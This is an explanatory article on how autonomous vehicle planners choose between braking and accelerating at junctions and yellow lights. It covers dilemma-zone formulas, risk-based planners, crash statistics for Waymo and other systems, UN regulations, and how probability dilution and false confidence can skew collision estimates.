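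Sometimes neither option works. In another of Shetty and colleagues' examples, a car turning left at 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) detects a previously hidden pedestrian when it is 4 metres from the pedestrian's path. It can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared or brake at 4. Braking works if the pedestrian is less than 0.55 metres from the middle of the car's path, because the pedestrian will get across in time. Accelerating works if the pedestrian is more than 2.07 metres away. Between those distances, both lead to a conflict. The formula ignores the time it takes for the whole length of the car to pass, so the actual minimum distance for accelerating safely is greater than 2.07 metres.

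At 25 mph, the choice hardly changes when the car reaches the pedestrian's path. It gets there after 0.34 seconds if it accelerates and 0.38 seconds if it brakes, although braking would still lower the impact speed.

Human drivers strongly prefer braking. *Changes in Drivers' Visual Performance during the Collision Avoidance Process* describes an experiment in which drivers met a conflicting vehicle at a junction without signals. About 77% slowed down, 12% accelerated and 11% did nothing to avoid it.

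### A yellow light

Stopping at a traffic light can also be risky, because hard braking may surprise the driver behind. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and is 30 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow. The yellow lasts three seconds, the car takes half a second to react, and it must travel 20 metres past the line to clear the junction.

During the reaction time the car covers 7.5 metres. To stop in the remaining 22.5 metres, it has to brake at

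$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 22.5} = 5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If the car keeps its speed, it covers 45 of the 50 metres before the light turns red, so it is still in the junction. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared after reacting, it covers 51.25 metres and just clears the junction. By then it is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), which would usually be illegal on a road where 15 metres per second is a normal speed.

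In an invented example, braking has a 0.5% chance of a rear impact at 5 metres per second, and accelerating has a 0.1% chance of a side impact at 20 metres per second.

| Action | Chance of a crash | Impact speed | Chance × speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.5% | 5 m/s | 0.125 |
| Accelerate | 0.1% | 20 m/s | 0.4 |

A planner that compares only collision probabilities accelerates, because a crash is then one-fifth as likely as when braking. If the planner instead multiplies each probability by the square of the impact speed, it brakes, because a side impact while accelerating would be 16 times as severe as a rear impact while braking. Accelerating would be less risky by this second measure if the chance of a side impact were below about 0.03%, or if the rear impact happened at more than about 9 metres per second.

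Two real crashes in Shanghai show a similar difference in severity. In *Accident-driven human-like trajectory planning for permissive left turns*, Wang and Zhang (2026) reconstructed them from a Chinese accident database. In the first, a driver turning left forced their way in front of an oncoming vehicle doing 65 km/h. Both braked hard, but at impact the oncoming vehicle was doing 33 km/h and the turning car 12 km/h. In the second, a driver hesitated during a left turn and slowed from 17 to 8 km/h, and the car behind, doing 16 km/h, ran into the back of theirs. If the first crash was at right angles, the square of its closing speed was about 20 times that of the second. Wang and Zhang chose the two crashes as examples of opposite mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

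### The dilemma zone

The car in the yellow-light example is in what traffic engineers call a dilemma zone. It is too close to the junction to stop safely or comfortably, but it would have to speed up to clear the junction before the light turns red. *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, 1960) analyses this situation.

Two distances from the stop line define the zone:

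$$x_c = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad x_0 = v\,t_y - L$$

The distance $x_c$ is the shortest in which the car can stop, given a reaction time $t_r$ and the hardest acceptable braking $b$. The distance $x_0$ is the furthest the car can be from the line and still clear the junction at constant speed during a yellow of length $t_y$. If $x_0$ is less than $x_c$, the stretch between them is the dilemma zone.

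In the example, $x_0$ is 25 metres, and $x_c$ depends on how hard the car is allowed to brake. Gazis and colleagues considered a third of the acceleration due to gravity, about 3.3 metres per second squared, feasible but too hard for normal driving. With that limit, $x_c$ is about 42 metres, so the dilemma zone runs from 25 to 42 metres. If the planner allows braking at 7 metres per second squared, $x_c$ drops to under 24 metres and the car can stop from anywhere in the old zone, but the stop is more violent and the risk of being hit from behind may be higher.

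Accelerating works in only part of the dilemma zone. At 2 metres per second squared, the car can clear the junction from up to about 31 metres away. Between 31 and 42 metres, it can neither clear the junction in time nor stop within the braking limit. *The Dilemma-Zone Calculation* (Improbable Research, 2014) reprints a passage in which Gazis and colleagues say that the zone remains even for drivers willing to accelerate far beyond the speed limit.

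A longer yellow does. Setting $x_0$ equal to $x_c$ gives the shortest yellow that leaves no dilemma zone:

$$t_{\min} = t_r + \frac{v}{2b} + \frac{L}{v}$$

With the gentler braking limit, the example needs a yellow of 4.1 seconds instead of 3. Gazis and colleagues timed real traffic lights and calculated the required yellow for 15 of them. With that braking limit and the average reaction time of 1.14 seconds they had measured, 14 of the 15 yellows were too short. Most were still too short even if drivers reacted faster and braked very hard. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) later showed that the formula removes the dilemma for a car travelling at the speed limit, and that a slower driver caught in the zone may still clear the junction.

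The 1960 analysis required the car to be out of the junction before red. Many lights now have an all-red phase, during which every direction waits. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) sets a looser condition for automated cars, which must enter before the light turns red and leave before the all-red phase ends. The car in the example could then keep its speed. It would enter after two seconds and leave after 3.3, so an all-red phase of half a second would be enough. Shetty and colleagues say the phase typically lasts two to three seconds. A planner that does not account for it could speed up unnecessarily, or brake hard when it has time to drive through normally.

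*VISTA-DZ* (2026) notes that human drivers differ widely in where they switch from going to stopping. A planner can be much more consistent. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. In 119 runs at a traffic light, Autoware always stopped when it was at least 1.93 seconds from the line and always went when it was 1.64 seconds away or less.

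Those tests took place at about 5 metres per second, where stopping from 1.93 seconds away takes only gentle braking. At 15 metres per second, stopping from the same time away takes three times the deceleration. A fixed threshold in seconds would require much harder braking at higher speeds.

### Speeding up inside the junction

A car that stops inside the conflict zone stays in the path of cross traffic. Shetty and colleagues suggest that roadside equipment should warn nearby cars about red-light runners. A car warned before it reaches the conflict zone should brake, and one already inside should accelerate to get out.

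McGill, Rosman and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute and MIT built a planner that follows a similar principle, described in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections* (2019). They designed it for junctions without traffic lights, where buildings or other vehicles may hide cross traffic.

The planner divides each lane of cross traffic into short segments and adds up the risk from all of them:

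$$r = \sum_{l} \sum_{i \in l} P(E_i \mid C_i)\, P(C_i \mid O)$$

For segment $i$ of lane $l$, $P(C_i \mid O)$ is the probability that the segment contains a vehicle, given the sensor observations $O$, and $P(E_i \mid C_i)$ is the probability that a vehicle there would lead to an incident. Incidents include collisions, near misses, sudden braking and uncomfortably small gaps, so $r$ is the expected number of all these events, regardless of severity.

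The planner accounts for sensor errors when estimating whether a segment contains a vehicle. In the experiments, it used an 85% chance of detecting a vehicle in a visible segment and a 5% chance of reporting one that wasn't there. Where the view is blocked, it uses the expected amount of traffic instead of treating the road as empty.

The probability of an incident depends on how far away the other vehicle is and on $t_c$, the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the junction. The probability is zero if the other vehicle is too far away to arrive within that time, and one if it is too close to stop comfortably. Between those two distances, the probability falls exponentially with distance, because a driver further away has more chance to notice the ego vehicle and slow down.

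A faster crossing shortens $t_c$, which removes the more distant segments from the sum. This is the same effect as in the $L/v$ formula. Only one segment of each lane would count if the ego vehicle could cross almost instantly, but if it crossed very slowly, any vehicle in view, however far away, would keep it from entering.

The planner lets the car enter when $r$ is below 0.02. Until then, the car creeps towards the junction, slowing as it gets closer, which also gives it a better view of the road. After it enters, a different rule sets its speed:

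$$v' = \max\left(\frac{L_p}{t_c^{\max}},\ v\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed the car would otherwise drive at, $v'$ is the speed the planner commands, $L_p$ is the length of path left, and $t_c^{\max}$ is the longest clearing time that keeps $r$ under the threshold. Suppose a model car has 3 metres left and can take up to 3 seconds to clear them, so it must drive at 1 metre per second or more. If another vehicle appears and cuts the limit to 2 seconds, the minimum speed rises to 1.5 metres per second.

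This rule can raise the car's speed but never lower it below $v$. McGill and colleagues also cap the clearing time so that the car cannot stop in the junction. Because $r$ leaves out severity, the planner never calculates that extra speed does more harm than good, so the only limit on the speed it chooses is the car's top speed.

The team tested the planner with one-tenth-scale cars. The ego vehicle had to turn left into a two-lane road where six other cars drove in a loop. Virtual obstacles blocked the ego vehicle's view. A turn succeeded if the ego vehicle completed it without touching another car. The team compared the planner with a simpler one that started the turn as soon as it detected a large enough gap.

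| Set-up | Trials | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk planner, full autonomy | 30 | 77% | 5.89 s |
| Gap planner, full autonomy | 20 | 75% | 3.79 s |
| Human expert with risk planner | 20 | 85% | 9.68 s |
| Human expert with gap planner | 20 | 65% | 8.93 s |
| Human expert alone | 20 | 90% | 9.96 s |

In full autonomy, the two planners performed almost equally well overall, but their results varied widely between settings. With traffic at 0.75 metres per second, the risk planner succeeded in 90% of turns and the gap planner in 70%. At 0.5 metres per second, the risk planner's success rate dropped to 70%, and the gap planner collided every time other cars were nearby. After the team increased the gap planner's required gap from 0.2 to 0.6 metres, it succeeded in 80% of turns.

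The 75% total is the average of 70% and 80%, so it appears to leave out the runs in which the gap planner always failed. If there were ten of those, including them would lower the gap planner's success rate to 50%. The risk planner would then look considerably better overall, though it was no better than a gap planner with a sensible setting.

The trials do not show whether speeding up inside the junction helped, because the team never ran the risk planner without that rule. They do suggest that the planner underestimated risk. It was supposed to enter only when the expected number of incidents was below 0.02, yet seven of the 30 fully autonomous turns ended in contact.

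### Entering and then braking

A car that starts to enter a junction and then abandons the manoeuvre can face the risks of both accelerating and stopping. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (Puphal, Probst and colleagues, 2023) reports this finding from simulations at Honda's research institute in Germany. The self-driving car waited at a T-junction and then turned right into traffic moving at 10 metres per second. It had to take the bend slowly enough to stay in control, then speed up to match the traffic.

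Their planner compares four kinds of speed profile: stopping, keeping speed, accelerating, and two speed changes in a row. The last kind suits the turn, because the car can speed up to a safe cornering speed first and to the speed of the traffic afterwards. For each profile, the planner estimates the risk of a collision and of losing control in the bend, using survival analysis to add them up over time. It weights each by the expected damage and executes the profile with the lowest cost:

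$$C = R - B$$

$R$ is the risk and $B$ is the benefit of making progress, less a penalty for harsh changes of speed. The benefit is essential because the car starts from a standstill behind the stop line, where almost nothing can hit it, so a planner that minimised risk alone would rarely move the car. The risk of losing control also limits the car's speed, and the planner from Toyota and MIT has no equivalent.

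Puphal and colleagues compared this planner with an adapted car-following model, which adjusts a vehicle's acceleration to the vehicle ahead. To decide whether to merge, the model calculated how much the ego vehicle and the vehicle behind would have to accelerate or brake if the ego vehicle were already in the main traffic. With this model, the ego vehicle crashed or came within a metre of another vehicle in 37% of runs. Often it started to merge but couldn't accelerate fast enough because of the bend. The model's conditions for merging then no longer held, so the vehicle braked in the path of the traffic. With the risk-based planner, the vehicle behind never came closer than 15 metres.

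The team also made a version of the car-following model that predicted the whole merge in advance and started merging only if its conditions would hold throughout. It had no accidents either, and kept the vehicle behind at least about 14 metres away. Looking ahead was evidently enough to avoid the crashes, so the comparison does not prove that minimising risk prevented them. The risk-based planner did make better use of the gaps, leaving more of the space in front of the ego vehicle, at least in a simulation where it knew every vehicle's position and speed exactly.

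Autoware made a similar mistake in two of the roundabout tests by Liu and colleagues. The ego vehicle approached the merge point at 4.2 to 4.5 metres per second, almost side by side with a car travelling at about 2. The ego vehicle was ahead when it braked, about 3 metres before the merge point, and had slowed to about 0.5 metres per second just after that point. The other car then hit it from behind in all six runs. Given the difference in speed, the ego vehicle would probably have been safe if it had kept going without accelerating.

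In tests of Autoware with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, 78 of 99 runs ended in a collision. In 15 of the other 21, the car passed the crossing point before the pedestrian, at a steady 5 metres per second. Many of the runs that ended in collisions had started with the pedestrian's path just as close. Getting past first can therefore work, but Autoware hadn't chosen to do so and started braking only after it had passed. Its overall crash rate in simulated traffic was about 1,000 times that of human drivers, so its mistakes may not be typical of commercial systems.

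### Losing the option to stop

A car that accelerates towards a junction quickly loses the ability to stop before reaching it. In the yellow-light example, the car can stop at the line by braking at 5 metres per second squared right after its reaction time. If it accelerates instead, a third of a second later even braking at 7 metres per second squared won't stop it at the line. Holding its speed would keep stopping possible for only about a tenth of a second longer.

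Accelerating also means the car needs more room to stop after the junction. Braking at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second reaction, it needs about 24 metres to stop from 15 metres per second and 39 metres from 20. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* therefore also requires that a car going through a yellow light be able to stop before any obstacle beyond the junction. A queue 30 metres past the exit would rule out accelerating to 20 metres per second, even if the junction were clear.

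Braking is easier to reverse than accelerating. If the York car starts braking and the truck turns off before the junction, the car can release the brakes and carry on, having lost a second or two. If the car accelerates and the truck turns out to be faster than predicted, the car may have no room left to stop. The lowest-predicted-risk rule doesn't account for this difference, because it scores each trajectory as if the car will follow it to the end.

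## Is stopping a safe default?

Stopping has its own risks because other vehicles can hit a stopped car, a possibility the York example left out. A designer might still have the car brake in a straight line whenever it predicts a collision, without comparing the risks, because braking is easier to reverse than accelerating. This policy needs no risk figures and very little information.

### The argument for braking

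Braking makes a collision less violent if one still happens. A car travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared loses about three-quarters of its kinetic energy in one second. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared instead, it gains about 31% over the same second. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) cites research in which pedestrians were more than five times as likely to die from an impact at 50 km/h as from one at 30 km/h.

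Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, argues that a car facing an unavoidable collision should always brake in a straight line rather than swerve. The paper responds to thought experiments in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. It covers only cases where the car will hit something whether or not it swerves and no other vehicle is involved.

The main argument is that braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip, so a car that swerves must either brake less and hit harder, or exceed its grip and skid. A skidding car may spin and hit something side-on, where it protects its occupants least. Davnall quotes a British estimate that an impact at 30 mph kills 3% of drivers if it is frontal and 25% if it is on the driver's side.

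Swerving also requires information the car rarely has, such as what is beside the road, whether the verge is level and whether anyone is standing out of view. People nearby may react to the swerve too. For example, children who have run into the road might jump back onto the pavement just as the car steers towards it. Other road users expect a car in trouble to brake, so they can respond more easily if it does.

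The grip argument is weaker than Davnall makes it sound. The paper describes the braking and steering forces as simply adding up, but they act at right angles, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. If the tyres can supply 8 metres per second squared in total, swerving at 5 leaves

$$\sqrt{8^2 - 5^2} \approx 6.2 \text{ m/s}^2$$

for braking, instead of 3. A moderate swerve costs fairly little braking.

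Swerving can avoid some collisions that braking can't. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction. They tried 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road. Emergency braking avoided the truck in 45% of them, and steering avoided it in 81%. The average impact speed was 18.9 km/h with braking and about 9 km/h with steering. Above about 56 km/h, braking alone never avoided the collision.

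In the simulation, the sensors always located the truck and the edges of the road correctly, an assumption Davnall rejects. The simulation also weighted every combination equally, however rare it would be in traffic. In a separate set of eight runs, dodging never reduced the harm if the gap beside the truck was narrow, while emergency braking did so half the time. So "never swerve" is too strong as a claim about physics, but it may still be a sensible policy for a car that can't measure the gap reliably.

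### Does the argument extend to accelerating?

Davnall never discusses accelerating, and the grip argument doesn't rule it out, because a car speeding up in a straight line isn't steering and usually needs less grip than one braking hard.

The other arguments do count against accelerating. It raises the impact speed, it surprises people, and it works only if the car correctly predicts when the other vehicle will arrive. The truck could also hit the accelerating car in the side, whereas a car that brakes too late hits the truck with its front, which has a crumple zone.

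However, Davnall's argument depends on the car's own motion being the main source of danger. At a junction, the truck is also dangerous, even if the car stops. Davnall briefly considers a truck coming head-on and concludes that sharp braking directly increases only the risk of being hit from behind. That is reasonable in this case, because braking gives the truck driver more room to correct. The conclusion doesn't hold for a crossing truck once the car is in the conflict zone, so the argument supports braking only before the car enters that zone.

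Experiments haven't settled whether stopping is a safe default, because researchers who test braking against other manoeuvres tend to leave out accelerating. Arab and colleagues compared braking only with steering and drifting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planner that uses a language model to choose among eight emergency responses, which include braking, changing lanes and sliding the car sideways to a stop, but not speeding up. In their main example, a truck runs a yellow light from the left while pedestrians cross ahead, and the car slides round so that the truck hits its rear instead of its cabin.

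### What people think the car should do

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments in which members of the public considered a similar choice. In the first, 872 people read about a pedestrian who suddenly enters a car's path. The car could stay in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve right and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The researchers set the chance of hitting the pedestrian at 20%, 50% or 80%. They gave the chance of hitting the bystander as 50% or said that the car couldn't estimate it.

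Meder and colleagues conclude that people see staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even where it doesn't minimise expected loss. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, which summarises the study, reports that more than 85% of participants preferred staying in the lane. That figure probably doesn't apply to every combination of risks, since the paper's abstract reports that preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities. About 70% preferred staying when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Participants still found staying more acceptable when the pedestrian and the bystander each faced a 50% risk, and nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was only 20%.

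The second experiment, with 766 people, tested whether the outcome changed their judgement. About 40% said that swerving was the right choice when the car hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it hit someone. The outcome made no difference to how people judged a car that stayed in its lane. A company whose car does something unusual therefore risks much harsher criticism if the manoeuvre goes wrong, even if the decision was sound.

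These results are weaker evidence about braking than they seem, because the car made an emergency stop in both options and participants chose only whether it stayed in its lane. Many may have objected to swerving because it endangered a bystander who had been safe. Accelerating past a truck keeps the car in its lane and needn't endanger anyone new, so people might judge it differently.

### Rear-end collisions

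The most obvious risk of braking is that the driver behind doesn't react in time. Davnall accepts this and gives the example of a tarpaulin blowing into the road in front of a car with a truck close behind it. Braking gently and driving into the tarpaulin would clearly be better than stopping abruptly. But Davnall doubts that a car can reliably tell which objects are worth hitting, and adds that rear impacts are usually mild, because both vehicles start at about the same speed.

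Rear-end crashes, whether mild or severe, tend to hurt the people in the front vehicle. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) examines 2,273 of these crashes in Texas and reports a higher share of injuries in the struck vehicle than in the striking one. A hard stop can also cause a crash further back. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that the first driver behind may stop in time, but each driver's delay adds to the next, so the danger grows along the queue. A planner that considers only the nearest vehicle behind the car will miss this risk.

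If self-driving cars braked in ways that often surprised people, other vehicles should rear-end them unusually often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. It counted only those Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

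| Crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Vehicle runs into the one ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The last two rows cover only crashes between two vehicles. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, but that estimate is based on 13 crashes, and the interval around it just includes no difference. Such crashes made up 20% of Waymo's total, compared with 11% for human drivers, because the gap between Waymo and human drivers was even larger for other crashes. A high share of rear-end crashes is therefore poor evidence that a car brakes too much.

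Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares types of crash instead of crash rates, which allows the study to cover every US operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the car in front. Jang points out that abrupt braking by automated cars could inflate this ratio, but finds no sign of that, because automated cars were stationary in rear-end crashes less often than human-driven cars were (52% against 65%). This check is weak, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit.

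The latest crash reports suggest that rear impacts remain common. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. With at least 100 million miles driven, that is at most about 0.48 per million miles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.26 in the table because the two counts use different definitions. For example, the earlier study generally excluded people who complained of pain and then left the scene.

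There is no reliable figure for how many rear-end crashes follow hard braking. Of the 48 rear-end crashes involving a Waymo, 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a light, four after it had stopped for a passenger, and one while it was in a line of stopped cars. It was moving in 13 others and yielding in six. Braking is most likely to have contributed to those 19 crashes, or 40% of the total. This estimate is rough, because a car waiting at a light may have braked sharply to get there.

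A simulation gives a much lower figure. In *AETHER* (2026), which tested four research planners, the self-driving car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before only 6% of the collisions that weren't its fault. Nearly all of these were rear-end collisions. But the other cars were replaying recorded journeys and couldn't react, so many of them would have hit any car that drove more slowly than the one in the recording. Such collisions became much rarer when the other cars could react.

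### Stopping in the wrong place

Where a car stops can matter more than how hard it brakes. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that took a wrong route onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle hit the Waymo, so a planner that counts only collisions involving its own car would assign this outcome zero risk.

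Stopping part-way through a turn can also cause a crash. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who had entered against a red light. The cyclist rode into the side of the car. Understanding AI suggests the collision might not have happened if the car had kept moving.

In Jang's data, the automated car was stationary at impact in 20% of crashes between vehicles driving straight across each other's paths, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of the automated cars may have stopped in a sensible place and been unlucky. The figures show that stopping often fails to prevent a collision at a junction, but not whether moving on would have prevented it.

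A railway crossing is the clearest exception to the rule that stopping is safe. A train can't steer and may need more than a kilometre to stop, so a car on the tracks must get off them. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should keep going if they have already passed the stop line when the amber light comes on. A car that brakes by default needs at least this exception, so it has to predict where it would come to rest.

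### Injuries and false alarms

Hard braking can injure people without any collision. Workplace safety records obtained by TechCrunch show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains (Richman, 2026, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*). One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking (BGR, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*).

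These reports don't give an injury rate because they don't include the number of miles or hours driven. They do show a gap in the risk formula, which assigns zero severity to any outcome without a collision. Braking for the children may well have been right, but the formula would have given the driver's injury a severity of zero.

Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the system detected something in the road that wasn't there. US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox in 2024 after motorcycles ran into the backs of two of its cars that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024).

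A planner can brake for many false alarms and still be reducing risk. Suppose the object ahead is real with probability $p$, hitting it would do harm $H$, and braking hard does an average harm $h$ to the occupants and the traffic behind. If braking would avoid the object, it is the better choice whenever

$$p > \frac{h}{H}$$

If $H$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.001, the car should brake for anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being real. At a 1% chance, 99 of every 100 stops would be unnecessary, but braking would still do less harm overall. If the planner leaves $h$ out, it would brake however small $p$ is, and so would stop unnecessarily far more often than it should.

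### The freezing-robot problem

A cautious planner may also find no acceptable way to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing-robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper about robots moving through crowds. A robot predicts the area where each person might be, and the further ahead it predicts, the larger that area becomes. In a dense crowd, these areas soon cover every route, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though a person could walk through easily.

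More accurate forecasts don't solve the problem. Trautman and Krause argue that even if the robot knew each person's intended path exactly, a dense crowd might contain no gap wide enough for it. People get through because others make room for them, and the robot's forecasts leave that out.

A car with a risk threshold can freeze in the same way. If each of ten pedestrians near a junction independently adds a 0.5% chance of a collision, the total is about 4.9%. A planner with a 1% limit would wait, although it might accept the risk from any one pedestrian alone.

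Waiting seems safe partly because the planner looks only a few seconds ahead. Suppose a car has stopped in a live traffic lane, where the chance of a crash is 0.05% per second, and moving away carries a one-off risk of 1%. Over a four-second planning horizon, staying has a risk of about 0.2%, so the planner stays. It reaches the same answer in every later cycle. After ten minutes, the chance that someone has crashed is

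$$1 - e^{-0.0005 \times 600} \approx 26\%$$

If the car waits longer than about 20 seconds, moving away would have been safer. Each decision to stay has the lowest predicted risk, but together those decisions are much more dangerous than leaving.

Moving isn't always right either. Understanding AI contrasts a Waymo that stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes with a Cruise robotaxi that, after a crash in 2023, pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it.

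### What law and standards assume

Standards for automated driving treat stopping as the normal way to end a trip that has gone wrong. SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this the minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the lowest possible risk. The Waymo on the freeway was stable and stopped, but in a dangerous place.

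Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on, and should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except briefly or after a severe failure. From 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, stopping at that rate takes nine seconds and about 163 metres, which gives drivers behind time to react.

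When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre, in which it may brake as hard as it can and take evasive action where appropriate. Any braking above 5 metres per second squared counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation doesn't list accelerating as an option. It was also written for motorway-type roads without crossing traffic, so it offers little guidance for a junction.

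A broader regulation is coming. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The final text, Regulation 185, applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Late amendments changed its requirements for what a vehicle does when it can't continue.

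UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after its adoption. Early 2027 seems more likely, because the treaty behind the regulation normally gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them. According to the United Nations (2026) notification, the regulation won't apply in countries that have declared that they disagree with it or don't intend to apply it.

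Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. UN News reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules. Such a standard doesn't prescribe a manoeuvre for each emergency, so it appears to let a car accelerate out of danger if the manufacturer can show that a competent driver would have done no better by braking.

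## How can errors in the estimate favour the wrong manoeuvre?

A planner that chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk uses only the order of the estimates, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change its choice. It can choose the wrong manoeuvre when it underestimates one risk by more than another, because this can reverse their order. This can happen even when the sensors work as designed and every formula is correct.

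### More uncertainty, lower probability

Suppose the best estimate is that another vehicle will hit the ego vehicle dead centre, and that the two touch if their centres come within $R$ = 2 metres of each other. The estimate of their relative position has a standard error of $S$ metres in each of two directions. The collision probability is then

$$P = 1 - e^{-R^2/2S^2}$$

This is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that lies within 2 metres of its peak. If the error runs only along the lane, the bell curve has one dimension and the share is larger.

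| Position error $S$ | Collision probability, error in two directions | Collision probability, error along the lane only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 m | 39% | 68% |
| 10 m | 2% | 16% |

The best estimate is a direct hit in every row, and only the quality of the data changes. This is probability dilution. The effect is weaker for a truck that keeps to its lane, because the truck can be early or late but can't pass 10 metres to one side. An error of 10 metres is plausible for distant traffic, since an error of 2.5 metres per second in a truck's estimated speed puts the forecast 10 metres out after four seconds.

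When the vehicles are predicted to miss each other, the calculated probability of a collision first rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. For a predicted miss of 5 metres, the two-dimensional calculation gives about 0.08% at an error of 1 metre, 5.9% at 3.5 metres and 1.8% at 10 metres. A low figure can therefore mean either that the vehicles will almost certainly miss each other or that the future position of one of them is very uncertain.

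According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, one advantage of risk-based planning is that the car bases its safety distance on the level of uncertainty. Up to a point, more uncertainty does mean more distance. With a 1% limit on collision probability, a planner using this formula would need a predicted miss distance of about 10 metres when the error is 5 metres, and about 12 metres when the error is 10. Once the error exceeds about 14 metres, the planner needs no distance, because the formula gives a collision probability below 1% even for a predicted direct hit.

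Dilution also appears in risk models built for driving. In the model from *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, a 2023 paper, the uncertainty in each vehicle's position grows with time, so the computed likelihood of a collision falls the further ahead the model looks. In the model's simplest version, the likelihood is inversely proportional to the square root of the time, so an encounter four seconds ahead would get about half the likelihood of an otherwise identical one a second ahead.

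### False confidence

Most of the argument about dilution comes from people who protect satellites. They calculate the probability that two objects will collide at their closest approach, and typically move a satellite if that probability reaches 1 in 10,000. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, illustrate the problem using two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they probably aren't side by side, because few pairs of cars are, but we have no data showing that these two are far apart.

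*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that if the position error is ten times the combined size of two orbiting objects, the computed confidence that they will miss each other is at least 99.5%, regardless of the tracking data.

The false confidence theorem shows that this problem is general. If a method turns data into an ordinary probability distribution without infinitely sharp spikes, there is always some false statement to which it will give at least 99% confidence at least 99% of the time. The same is true for any other confidence level and frequency below 100%.

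The proof uses a tiny circle around the true value. A smooth distribution puts hardly any probability inside the circle, so it gives nearly all the probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside. For satellites, the circle is the combined size of the objects, and the false statement is that they will miss each other.

*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) finds that false confidence affects, roughly, claims that something lies outside a region with no dents or holes. "No collision" is such a claim. The effect depends on how large the error is relative to the vehicles. With an error of half a metre, the estimate still gives a predicted direct hit a collision probability of nearly 100%.

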